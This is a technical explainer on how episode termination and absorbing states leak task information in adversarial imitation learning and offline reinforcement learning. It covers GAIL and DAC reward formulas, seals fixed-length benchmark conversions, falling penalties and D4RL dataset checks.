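An expert that dives at the end of an episode is a poor demonstrator for an imitator that can't observe the time. If the dive takes the torso below the height limit before time runs out, the environment also records a termination. The expert's data then contain falls, and the discriminator learns to treat falling as expert behavior. The last few steps of each demonstration are worth checking before adding absorbing states.

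### Reward formulas with and without the absorbing state

Orsini and colleagues included the absorbing state among the choices they switched on and off at random in their large study. Their ten tasks used the five running robots and three jobs for a simulated hand: aligning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. The door and hammer jobs each counted as two tasks, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from people. To compare two options, the researchers took the 95th percentile of the scores under each, which is roughly what someone could expect after trying 13 random configurations. The scores were averages over all of training, so agents that learned quickly scored higher.

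The absorbing state removed the advantage that −log(1 − D) had on the five tasks with variable-length episodes. AIRL's reward then did best in every environment with machine-generated demonstrations, and log D was only slightly worse. On Humanoid and the pen task, −log(1 − D) did worse than both.

A comparison in only the usual setup would have favored −log(1 − D), largely because its positive sign suits robots that mustn't fall. Given the random search, one unlucky setting probably didn't cause this reversal. However, the study compares the formulas only with each other, not with an uninformative reward, so it can't show how much of any score came from the episode endings.

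With human demonstrations, by contrast, −log(1 − D) worked best on both tasks. The demonstrators could end an episode when they judged the task done, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Some human demonstrations were longer than that, so the agent couldn't have matched them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1 − D) works better when an exact match is impossible because the divergence it corresponds to puts a finite penalty on any mismatch. They caution against drawing general conclusions from two environments.

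That mismatch can also make the absorbing-state method fail. If only the expert can end an episode, only the expert's data contain the absorbing state, and the agent can never collect the reward for it. Before using the method, a researcher should confirm that the agent can end episodes in the same ways as the expert.

### One absorbing state for good and bad endings

Jena and colleagues object that DAC uses the same absorbing state however an episode ends. In a grid with a goal and a strip of lava, both endings lead to the same row of zeros with the same indicator, and so to the same reward from then on. If that reward makes up most of the return, the agent may not learn to choose the goal over the lava.

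A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and the lava two. Give the expert's moves a reward of 0.69, moves towards the lava nothing, and the absorbing state x per step. With γ = 0.99, the two routes return:

goal: 6.6 + 90.4x

lava: 98.0x

The lava has the higher return if x is above 0.88, which happens when the discriminator's output for the absorbing state exceeds 0.58. Early in training, an agent that wanders for 200 steps at a time raises that output to about 0.95, as in the earlier example, so the nearest ending has the highest return.

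The discriminator then partly corrects the mistake. If the agent starts dying after two steps, the absorbing state makes up a third of its data, the discriminator's output falls to 0.21, and the goal becomes the better choice again. But an agent that waited and stepped into the lava on the tenth step would match the expert's episode length and avoid this correction. Its only disadvantage would be low rewards for a few moves.

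To test the objection, Jena and colleagues ran the method on their five grid tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for the method and for the neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which they used without an absorbing state.

| Task | Can an episode terminate without success? | Absorbing-state method | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | no | 100 | 100 |
| DoorKey | no | 83 | 100 |
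| GoToDoor | yes | 26 | 97 |
| RedBlueDoors | yes | 70 | 91 |
| DistShift | yes | 76 | 97 |

The absorbing-state method failed most clearly on GoToDoor, where it scored 26 per cent. An agent that ignored the colours of the four doors would score about the same, and even a constant negative reward did better, at 38 per cent.

The other tasks are weaker evidence. DoorKey has only one ending, yet the method still failed in 17 per cent of episodes, so something besides confusion between endings must have caused those failures. Jena and colleagues suggest that the absorbing state's reward may have been unstable during training. They also rewrote DAC to use PPO, which discards old experience, whereas the original relies on reusing it. With three random seeds per task, a gap of 15 or 20 points could come from a single bad run.

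They also complain that DAC requires changing the environment, which may be impossible if a researcher can only call it through a fixed interface. That seems avoidable, since both Kostrikov and colleagues' pseudocode and Orsini and colleagues' implementation edit the recorded episodes instead, and need to know from the environment only whether each episode terminated or ran out of time. They further complain that DAC learns slowly because it has one more reward to learn. Orsini and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their scores favoured fast learning and they still judged the absorbing state crucial for variable-length episodes.

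Their study doesn't address the main objection, though, because every early ending in its five variable-length tasks is a failure, so one absorbing state is enough. For tasks that can end in either success or failure, one possible fix is to copy the final observation into the absorbing state instead of filling it with zeros. The discriminator could then learn separate rewards for ending in lava and ending at the goal.

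### Methods without a discriminator

Newer imitation methods often drop the discriminator, but they still have to assign a value to a finished episode. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) describes several of these methods. The simplest is SQIL, which gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every agent transition a reward of 0. Neither reward is negative, so if the code also assigns terminal states a value of zero, SQIL should share GAIL's bias towards long episodes.

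IQ-Learn trains a single network to estimate Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in state s. It doesn't store a reward, but one can be worked out from the estimates:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

IQ-Learn omits the V(s′) term after a termination, which sets the absorbing state's value to zero. The usual bias can therefore return even though IQ-Learn has no explicit reward function. ValueDICE also derives its reward from Q. In any method that does this, the code to check is the line that supplies V(s′) after a termination.

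Al-Hafez and colleagues show that a common version of IQ-Learn amounts to reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, one for expert data and one for the agent's. With their standard weights these are 2 and −2. At γ = 0.99, an agent that receives −2 for ever has a return of −200. If it crashes and the code counts nothing afterwards, the crash costs only 2, so crashing is a bargain. Their own method, LS-IQ, sets the value of the absorbing state to

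V(s_A) = r_A / (1 − γ)

where r_A is 2 in the expert's data and −2 in the agent's. A crash that the expert never has is then worth about −200, the same as continuing to behave badly.

The LS-IQ paper tested its treatment of terminal states on a toy task in which a moving point has to reach a central area and touching a forbidden area ends the episode. The expert never touches the forbidden area. The agent reached the target consistently with LS-IQ's treatment but not with IQ-Learn's.

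Al-Hafez and colleagues' results on simulated robots are harder to interpret. One version of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper, Walker2d and a humanoid robot called Atlas, which fall more often than Ant or HalfCheetah. They suspect that IQ-Learn doesn't penalise absorbing states enough. LS-IQ did better, but it also changes how the network learns from expert data, and they report that this change improved performance significantly. Comparing the two complete algorithms therefore doesn't isolate the effect of terminal states.

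A drone experiment comes closer to isolating it. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, trained a drone in simulation to fly fast between obstacles using depth images. An episode ended either well, when the drone reached its goal, or badly, when it hit something. They started from LS-IQ with r_A at 2 and −2, and found that the drone could receive a high reward for ending an episode dangerously close to an obstacle. They lowered the 2 to 0 and kept the −2.

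They also calculated the absorbing state's value with the closed form, because learning it by bootstrapping was often unstable. Kostrikov and colleagues had found the opposite. The two results may be compatible, because DAC multiplies a learned reward that keeps changing, while the drone's r_A is fixed.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with a version of LS-IQ that had the same network and settings but bootstrapped the absorbing state's value and kept r_A at 2 and −2. Al-Hafez and colleagues had already derived the closed form, so this baseline may not show LS-IQ at its best. In test flights towards a goal 60 metres away, the new method's drone flew an average of 64 metres through the sparsest trees and 40 through the densest, compared with 40 and 19 for the baseline. The treatment of terminal states clearly mattered, but the experiment changed two things at once and can't separate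 their effects.

Lowering the upper reward to 0 is also a small piece of task design. Kim and colleagues chose it after watching how the drone behaved around obstacles, so some of the drone's obstacle avoidance came from the researchers and not from the demonstrations. That is reasonable when the goal is a working drone, but it would count as leakage in a benchmark.

### What the indicator still gives away

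The absorbing-state method corrects a bias in the algorithm, but the benchmark's termination condition still reveals information about the task. According to the imitation documentation, the method only ensures that different algorithms can exploit this condition equally. That would also fit the results of Orsini and colleagues, where the advantage of −log(1 − D) may have disappeared because the other formulas could now use the same information.

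On Hopper, the indicator is 1 only after a fall. If the expert never falls, the discriminator can use that number alone to identify every absorbing transition as the agent's, without learning anything about hopping. The demonstrations now determine whether falling is rewarded or penalised, since they show that the expert avoids it. But someone who knew the task chose which postures count as a fall, and the method gives the learner that choice as a clearly labelled input.

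A control run can measure how much the label contributes to the score. It keeps the absorbing states but shows the discriminator only the indicator, hiding even the actions. On Hopper, an optimal discriminator would then output slightly more than 0.5 in every ordinary state and 0 in the absorbing state. All three reward formulas would teach the robot to stay up but contain no information about how the expert moves. If the full method scores no higher than this control, the demonstrations have contributed only the fact that the expert didn't fall. Removing the hint that the label gives requires episodes that continue after a fall.

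## Converting a benchmark to fixed-length episodes

For most of the running robots, setting `terminate_when_unhealthy=False` keeps an episode going until the time limit, even after a fall. Whoever converts the benchmark must still decide what happens in the remaining time. That choice affects how hard the task is and what the hidden score measures.

### What to do with a robot that has fallen

The simplest choice is to keep the simulation running after a fall. A robot that can get up again may then learn to recover, but Hopper can't, so one fall leaves it stuck for the rest of the episode. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) left Hopper out of their tests without resets for this reason.

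Another choice is to freeze the robot when the original episode would have ended. The seals package includes a wrapper, a layer of code around an environment, that does this. At every later step, the wrapper repeats the last observation, ignores the agent's actions and by default gives a hidden reward of 0, so the hidden return is the same as with termination. A car in MountainCar that reaches the flag after 120 steps scores −120 either way. Absorbing states with learned rewards serve a similar purpose but require changes to the learning code.

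The environment can also put the robot back on its feet without signaling to the learner that the episode ended, as a second seals wrapper does. To the learner, the robot appears to jump from nearly hitting the ground to standing at the start. Training stays concentrated on upright postures, but falling carries little penalty.

With any of these, the designer can make the hidden reward include a penalty for falling. The learner then has to infer the penalty from demonstrations or feedback, like the rest of the reward. If the training code passes the penalty to the learner directly, it again leaks information about the reward.

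### The 2017 procedure

Christiano and colleagues replaced the termination rules of their simulated robots with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The agent could learn about the penalty only from comparisons between clips about 1.5 seconds long (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot). When a program judged the clips, it included the penalty in each clip's total. A penalty applied at every step outside the range appears in any clip of a fallen robot, whereas a single penalty at the moment of the fall would appear only in clips that include that moment.

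The human judges worked from written instructions instead. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. For Ant, they were to put standing upright first. Human feedback on Ant worked significantly better than the simulated judge's, apparently because of that instruction. So the judges' feedback taught the robot to stay upright, which is how a learner is supposed to get that information.

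In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues hid both the loss of a life and the end of the game from the agent. The game still restarted, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. The simulated judge penalized the end of the game in every title except Pong, presumably because Pong also ends when the agent wins. They told human judges that a visible death was definitely bad, but that they should treat the play as average if the player was already dead when the clip began.

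An agent could also have read the reward off the screen. To prevent this, the researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro.

Their method therefore nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks without any help from episode endings. Their comparisons didn't include the same method with the endings restored, so they don't show how much the endings would have added.

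### Ready-made tasks and a default that refuses the rest

Researchers can use the converted environments in seals instead of writing their own. According to *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020), these versions remove side channels such as episode boundaries and visible scores, and add to the observation anything needed to compute the reward. For Hopper, they add the robot's horizontal position, because a reward network would otherwise have to infer forward progress from the speeds alone.

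The conversion is less complete for Atari. The games have constant-length episodes, but according to HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, most of them still show the score. The package has a wrapper for masking parts of the screen, so a user should check a few frames to confirm that the mask is on.

HumanCompatibleAI still labels its *seals* package (2020) an early beta, and development seems to have stopped. The activity log shows a move to Gymnasium in August 2023, which also switched the robot environments to version 4, and a small fix that September. A June 2025 listing shows seven open issues and no code pushed since that fix. Anyone who wants the version 5 rules has to convert the version 5 environments themselves.

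The 2023 update also changed the freezing wrapper so that it treats timeouts like terminations. If the original time limit is shorter than the new one, the wrapper will freeze a car that ran out of time, just as it freezes one that reached the flag. Setting the two limits equal or removing the original one prevents this. The wrapper never ends an episode, so the new limit has to be applied outside it.

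The DeepMind Control Suite avoids conversion altogether, because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) uses it for that reason.

The sister library, imitation, enforces the choice. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, provide three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, three imitation learning algorithms and one for preference comparisons. Its check for variable-length episodes, which stops training by default, applies to GAIL, AIRL and preference comparisons but not to behavioural cloning or DAgger. The imitation documentation gives three situations in which overriding it may be appropriate:

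- The researcher is studying the bias itself, as with Freire and colleagues' EarlyTerm tasks.
- A unit test needs to confirm that the code still runs on variable-length episodes.
- The ending is trivial and the target behaviour is complex, as with the robot that must solve a Rubik's cube. The write-up should then disclose the leak prominently.

The third exception is the easiest to misapply. On Humanoid, staying upright can earn half the expert's return or more, so most of the problem does not remain, though someone could argue that running is complex and falling is trivial. Passing the check also doesn't rule out other leaks. An Atari game with a fixed length would pass even if it leaked reward information through a visible score.

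### Scores with and without termination

The library's developers tested their implementations on five seals tasks, with ten runs of each. The table gives normalised scores from imitation's *Benchmark Summary*. The expert's return is estimated from the raw and normalised scores.

| Task | Expert's return | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,540 | 0.844 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
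| HalfCheetah | 1,670 | 0.923 | 0.963 | 0.627 |
| Hopper | 204 | 1.003 | 0.935 | 0.921 |
| Swimmer | 295 | 0.935 | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Walker2d | 2,500 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.461 |

Swimmer, a snake-like robot, already had fixed-length episodes, as did HalfCheetah, so only Ant, Hopper and Walker2d test the conversion. GAIL comes close to the expert on all three, which means it can learn from demonstrations without falls ending the episode. It clearly beats behavioural cloning only on Ant. The lack of a clear advantage on the other two would make sense if episode endings had been providing GAIL with information that cloning can't use, but plentiful demonstrations would also explain it.

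In the Hopper row, a normalised score of 1 means a return of only about 204. Under the default reward, a Hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000. If seals uses the same reward, the expert must spend most of the episode outside the permitted range, probably on the ground, so an imitator can match it almost perfectly without hopping.

Removing termination may have made the expert harder to train, but it can't be the only reason the expert is weak. The HalfCheetah expert is also weak, scoring 1,670, and HalfCheetah never ended episodes after a fall. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm earned about 13 points per step on a version of HalfCheetah, or about 13,000 over the same number of steps.

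(The summary also covers DAgger, but with what seem to be different constants. DAgger's raw score of 2,303 on Ant appears as 0.957, and the scale used for the other methods would make it about 0.92. It is safer to compare DAgger by raw score.)

None of these results comes with a matching run in which termination is switched on. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) does compare training with and without termination, on tasks that involve going to, picking up and moving objects. The agent has a "Done" action, which ends the episode in one version of the training.

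| Task | Success when Done ends the episode (%) | Success when it doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 99.7 | 63.8 |
| PickupLoc | 99.2 | 47.3 |
| PutNextLocal | 99.6 | 15.9 |

The large drop doesn't measure leakage. The agent can choose Done at any time, so the end of an episode doesn't indicate success the way reaching a flag does. The paper's explanation is that shorter episodes let the agent fit more attempts into the same number of steps.

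No controlled comparison seems to exist for the running robots. It would need to run the same imitation algorithm, demonstrations and seeds on three versions of a task: the original, which ends the episode when the robot falls, one that puts the robot back on its feet without signaling an ending, and one that leaves it on the ground. Since the first two both keep the robot upright during training, any difference between their results would mostly come from what the learner gains from the ending itself. Comparing the second and third would mostly show the effect of time wasted on the ground.

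One expert that never falls could supply the demonstrations for all three. The fall rule would never apply to it, so researchers could train it with termination on and use its recordings in each. This would also avoid experts like the one on seals Hopper.

### What the learner loses

Suppose an untrained robot falls after 20 steps. If the episode ends when it falls, the robot immediately gets another try, so 1,000 steps contain 50 attempts at staying up. If the episode continues, they contain one attempt and 980 steps on the ground. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to reproduce recorded motions, compares this to training a classifier on very unbalanced data. Much of the network's capacity goes into modelling a character struggling in vain on the ground.

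*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* reports that neither algorithm learned to move without termination. Its explanation is that even a loose termination rule, such as a minimum height, greatly reduces the number of states the agent has to deal with.

Wan and colleagues ran four reinforcement learning algorithms on five tasks without ever resetting the robot, for 3 million steps and with ten runs each. They then added random resets with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. With the best reset probability, SAC's improvement over a random policy was 15 times as large as without resets on Swimmer, and three times as large on a task where a humanoid must stand up.

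The recordings suggest two reasons. In one humanoid run, the robot stayed stuck in a poor position that it could in principle have left, and a reset would have moved it out. On Swimmer, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving input values that were new to it. When the researchers wrapped the angle to a single turn, three of the four algorithms did far better without any resets.

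A fixed-length benchmark is milder than this because it still resets the robot at the time limit. A reset probability of 0.001 gives one reset per 1,000 steps on average, about as often as the standard robots are reset when they never fall. So conversion may keep much of the benefit of resets, although resets this rare are little help to a Hopper that falls at step 20.

Tasks with a goal have a different problem, which amy12xx raises about seals. The conversion leaves the set of actions unchanged, so it is unclear what an agent should do after reaching the goal. If an expert reaches the goal in 10 steps and the episode lasts 200, 95 per cent of the recorded steps come afterwards. Behavioural cloning would then mostly fit actions that have no effect. A discriminator might learn to recognise the expert by its actions after reaching the goal, and penalise an agent that solved the task equally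 well but acted differently afterwards.

Some grid worlds have a "done" action, which the agent can repeat until the episode ends. In other environments, the researcher can freeze the final state and record the same neutral action for the expert and the agent. If the physics continues instead, the task needs a new rule, for example on whether a car that reaches the flag has to stay there.

### How a falling penalty changes the task

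The version that silently resets a fallen robot needs a penalty large enough to make falling not worthwhile. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) showed this on Hopper in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*. They modified SAC to treat a fall as an ordinary step leading to a new starting position, so the robot's experience never ended. The robot learned to dive forward, fall, reappear upright and dive again.

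The diver had a higher average reward per step than ordinary SAC in most runs. But it earned less than 1,000 between resets, and standing still earns about that much. The survival bonus couldn't prevent the diving, because the agent now lost only one point of bonus when it fell, instead of all the rewards that would have followed.

Suppose hopping earns 2.4 points per step for speed, while diving earns 3 but causes a fall every 50 steps. Diving then earns 0.6 × 50 = 30 more points than hopping between falls, so the penalty must exceed 30 points per fall for hopping to score higher. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the survival bonus and subtracted 500 points for each fall. With that reward, the modified algorithm did as well as ordinary SAC when they scored both by the original rules. They used penalties of 100 for Walker2d and 50 for Ant and Humanoid.

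Wan and colleagues show how much the size of the fall penalty affects a policy's behavior. They kept the survival bonus and subtracted 10 points for each fall. Over 10,000 steps on Humanoid, SAC trained this way earned 8.0 points per step and fell about 164 times, while SAC trained on ordinary episodes earned 6.2 and fell once or twice. In a separate experiment, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls from 215 to 2 but left the reward per step almost unchanged, at 7.6. Because policies with similar rewards can fall at such different rates, a converted benchmark should report falls as well as reward.

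Silent resets also let a robot that keeps falling keep most of the survival bonus. A random policy on Wan and colleagues' Humanoid earned about 4.6 points per step. Ignoring the penalty for control effort, a robot that fell every 25 steps and didn't move forward would earn the same amount, because it would get a 5-point bonus each step and lose 10 points per fall, or 0.4 per step. A robot that can't stand can earn more than half of the best score, so the bonus has to be removed from the score.

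An imitation learner doesn't receive the hidden penalty, so it has to learn from the demonstrations not to fall. GAIL's discriminator can discourage falling indirectly. If the expert is in a starting position once every 1,000 steps and an agent that keeps diving is in one once every 50, starting positions are 20 times as common in the agent's data. An optimal discriminator then outputs 1/21, or about 0.05, for those positions, so the reward for reappearing upright is close to zero. Early in training, before the discriminator has learned this, an agent may still earn more reward by being put back on its feet than by staying on the ground.

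With fixed-length episodes, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but a large constant can still interfere with learning. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward, almost every combination of algorithm and task performed much worse, and some did worse than a random policy. The constant part of GAIL's reward is far smaller than 100. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed the problem, and this is safe when episodes can't terminate early.

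Farrahi and Mahmood kept the resets after falls throughout. They think learning to stand up again with the original rewards would be much harder, if not impossible. When they removed only the timed resets, their basic algorithm failed or learned much more slowly in most runs on a simple arm-reaching task, but none of the methods they tried failed on Hopper or Walker2d. For those two robots, resets after falls seem to matter more than resets at regular intervals.

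### What can still leak

The starting position contains information about the task. Hopper begins every episode standing, which is one of the postures the demonstrations are supposed to teach. Starting some episodes with the robot lying down would remove this help, but the expert would then have to demonstrate getting up. Hopper can't get up, and for the other robots getting up is a different task.

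The `info` record can still reveal when the original episode ended. The seals wrapper that silently resets the environment stores the last observation before the reset in `info` as `terminal_observation`. The freezing wrapper returns an empty record for every frozen step, so a change from a full record to an empty one shows exactly when the original episode ended. As with ordinary environments, the learner should get a copy with this information removed.

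Observations can also leak information about how well the agent is doing. A frozen frame is easy to recognise, since nothing else in a physics simulation stays perfectly still. If only failures lead to frozen frames, they mark a fall as clearly as the absorbing-state indicator does. The horizontal position that seals adds to observations also lets a discriminator separate a good runner from a bad one by how far each has travelled. In Atari games, the display of remaining lives can reveal a death even when the score is hidden.

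An agent can also learn part of the task from the environment's physics, even when episodes have a fixed length. A Hopper that falls can't get up, so a curious agent has a reason to stay upright, where it would have more to explore.

The control runs are worth repeating after the conversion. If an agent trained on a constant reward still scores well above an untrained policy, either a leak remains or the algorithm adds a reward of its own, as soft actor-critic does. Testing a policy that sends no motor commands is also useful, because it shows how much of the score comes from the starting position and the reset rule.

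## Checking recorded datasets for the same leak

Converting an environment to fixed-length episodes only helps if the learner practises in it. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has to find a good policy only from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the recordings stopped whenever the robot fell, the data already reflect the rule that a fall ends the episode.

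To test reward learning on a recorded dataset, researchers hide its rewards, learn a replacement from preferences or demonstrations, label every transition with it and train a policy. They then use the policy's score to judge the learned reward. However, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that on many standard datasets, replacing every reward with zero or a constant worked about as well as using the true rewards, and sometimes better.

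### Why a zero reward can produce a good policy

An offline learner can't try an action that is missing from the recordings, so if it overestimates the value of that action, it can't correct the mistake. Most offline algorithms are therefore *pessimistic*. They keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or assign low values to anything the data don't cover.

Suppose episodes last at most five steps, and the dataset holds two recordings of a robot that starts from the same standing position:

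- **Recording A:** the robot lunges, stumbles and falls, and the recording stops after two steps.
- **Recording B:** the robot hops five times and reaches the time limit.

Every transition has a reward of zero. A simple pessimistic algorithm works backwards from the end of each recording, without discounting, and gives a value of −10 to any state that comes before the time limit and has no recorded action.

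1. Recording B reaches the time limit, where nothing more can happen, so its last state is worth 0. Each hop adds a reward of 0, so starting with a hop is also worth 0.
2. Recording A stops at step 2 with the robot on the ground. The data contain no action from there, so that state is worth −10.
3. Starting with a lunge is worth 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.
4. The policy therefore starts with a hop.

With a reward of −1 per step, hopping totals −5 and lunging totals −2 − 10 = −12, so the policy still hops. In a live environment, where a fall ends the episode with no further penalty, lunging would score higher, with −2 against −5 for hopping. Pessimism reverses that preference as long as the penalty for missing data exceeds 3, the amount the policy would have lost over the three missing steps.

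In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) use the term "survival instinct" for this tendency to stay where the data continue. They prove that several offline algorithms have it when made pessimistic enough. It produces good behaviour only when the data are biased so that policies that stay within the recordings also do well on the real task.

Their grid world shows that the pessimistic algorithm isn't simply copying the most common behaviour. Of 500 recorded episodes, 400 walk into lava and stop there, and 100 reach the goal. Behavioural cloning copied the majority and scored −1.19. The pessimistic algorithm scored 0.92, the best possible return, whether it was trained on the true rewards or on zero, random or negated ones.

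The result depends on how the dataset records a fall. If recording A marks the fall as a termination with a value of zero, lunging and hopping are both worth 0 under a zero reward, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues therefore deleted the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d fell. They did so knowing that falling was bad, so the deletion itself leaks a little information about the task.

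### Wrong rewards on recorded robots

Li and colleagues used D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets. For each robot, D4RL has recordings from an untrained policy (random), a partly trained one (medium) and a well-trained one (expert). It also has a mixture of the medium and expert recordings (medium-expert) and a varied set from many stages of training (medium-replay). The researchers replaced the true reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or its negative.

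The table gives ATAC's normalised scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten seeds. ATAC is one of the more pessimistic of the five algorithms.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
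| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | no falls | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | no falls | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | no falls | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

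On Hopper medium, a policy trained with zero reward outscored one trained with the true reward. The recorded episodes last 457 steps on average, but the zero-reward policy stayed up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000. An episode's score in that dataset is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that copies the recorded gait and stops falling has done most of the task.

The fairest comparison for the three wrong rewards is the true reward with falls deleted. On Hopper random, the score is 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with a zero reward, but deleting the falls and keeping the true reward already gives 18.8.

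The same check suggests a different explanation for an apparent failure of CQL, another popular offline algorithm. CQL scored 81.4 on Walker2d medium with the true reward and 2.0 with every reward set to zero. It scored 2.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted, so the missing falls are enough to explain the low score. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without any terminal states.

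On Hopper medium-replay, training with wrong rewards produced much worse policies than training with the true reward. The dataset contains recordings from many policies, so the algorithm can stay within the data in many ways and needs a correct reward to choose among them.

### Separating termination from expert data

Every HalfCheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, so the algorithm can't learn anything from episode length. On HalfCheetah expert, agents trained with wrong rewards still performed as well as those trained with the true reward, because an agent that stays close to expert recordings behaves like an expert. On HalfCheetah medium, agents trained with wrong rewards did about as well as cloning. On medium-expert they did considerably worse, since an agent could stay within the data by following either of two very different policies.

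Hopper medium shows the effect of termination more clearly. It contains no expert recordings, and cloning it scores only 53.3, but training on it with a zero reward scores 94.0. Hopper and HalfCheetah differ in other ways, so a test within a single dataset would be more convincing.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, supply one, although they ran it for another purpose. Their main algorithm, Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), clones the recorded actions but gives each one a weight of

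exp((R − V) / β)

where R is the return recorded after the action, V is the average return expected from that state, and β controls how much the difference matters. If every reward is zero, R and V are zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes ordinary behavioural cloning. If every reward is the same positive number, actions from longer recordings get more weight.

For example, two recordings might continue for 20 and 200 steps from the same state, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. Their returns are 18.2 and 86.6. With β = 50, the action from the longer recording gets 3.9 times the weight of the action from the shorter one.

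With AWR, the zero-reward score is the score from cloning the data, and any improvement from a constant reward comes from the length of the recordings. Shin and colleagues tested both zero and constant rewards, using each dataset's average reward as the constant. The table gives raw returns for some of their 17 datasets, averaged over three seeds. In Maze2D, a ball rolls through a maze, and Flow merge is a traffic simulation.

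| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Loss without the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 87.3 |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3 |
| Flow merge random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 57.7 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | 2.5 |
| Hopper random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
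| Hopper medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 0.0 |

Training with a constant reward beat training with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On the five HalfCheetah datasets, it did better on three and worse on two, as we would expect if the constant made no difference. With only three seeds, no single gap is reliable, but the overall pattern fits the formula. On the Hopper random dataset, behavior cloning achieved almost nothing, while a constant reward did as well as the true reward.

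Recordings that end on success can also have this leak. Li and colleagues tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They ended each recording when the arm succeeded and let failures run for 500 steps. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to the end of a failed recording because no data follow it, but the success marker acts as an absorbing state, where the agent can safely remain.

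On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward, 88 per cent with zero rewards and 92 per cent with negated rewards. Behaviour cloning succeeded 58 per cent of the time. On hand-insert, however, ATAC succeeded only 36 per cent of the time with zero rewards, compared with 80 per cent with the true reward. Li and colleagues added the success endings themselves, and expect no such bias in general without them. They don't report results for the same tasks without these endings, which would have measured the effect directly.

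### Which datasets can test a learned reward

Shin and colleagues wanted datasets on which a bad reward leads to a bad policy. The last column of their table is

loss = max(true − best trivial score, 0) / (true − worst trivial score)

where the trivial scores are those of the constant reward, the zero reward and a random policy. They set the threshold at 20 per cent and kept five datasets: the two mazes, Flow merge, HalfCheetah random and one in which a robot arm operates kitchen appliances.

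The first four contain random behaviour or journeys to many different goals, so copying the data doesn't solve the task. The kitchen dataset is a less secure choice because its score, to one decimal place, is 0.3 both with the true reward and with all rewards set to zero.

A loss of zero doesn't always mean a dataset is unsuitable, because the algorithm may have failed even with the true reward. On HalfCheetah expert, the algorithm AWR returned 468 with the true reward and 511 with a constant reward, while BEAR returned 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with a constant one. Only BEAR's result is good evidence that expert recordings make the reward unnecessary.

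The choice of algorithm also affects which datasets pass. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, AWR lost under 5 per cent without the true reward, but CQL's return fell from 5,603 to 1,145 with a constant reward and to −512, worse than a random policy, with zero rewards. Li and colleagues also trained CQL with zero rewards on HalfCheetah medium-replay data, and it did almost as well as behavioural cloning. They tuned CQL's degree of pessimism for each reward, which may explain the difference. Anyone using a published table to judge a dataset's suitability therefore needs to check that the algorithm and its settings match their own.

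Shin and colleagues then trained policies on rewards learned from simulated preferences, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. Their best versions scored 93.5 on Maze2D umaze and 93.6 on Hopper medium. On the same scale, a constant reward scores about 13 on the maze and 104 on Hopper, so the preferences clearly helped in the maze, but the learned reward did worse than a constant on Hopper.

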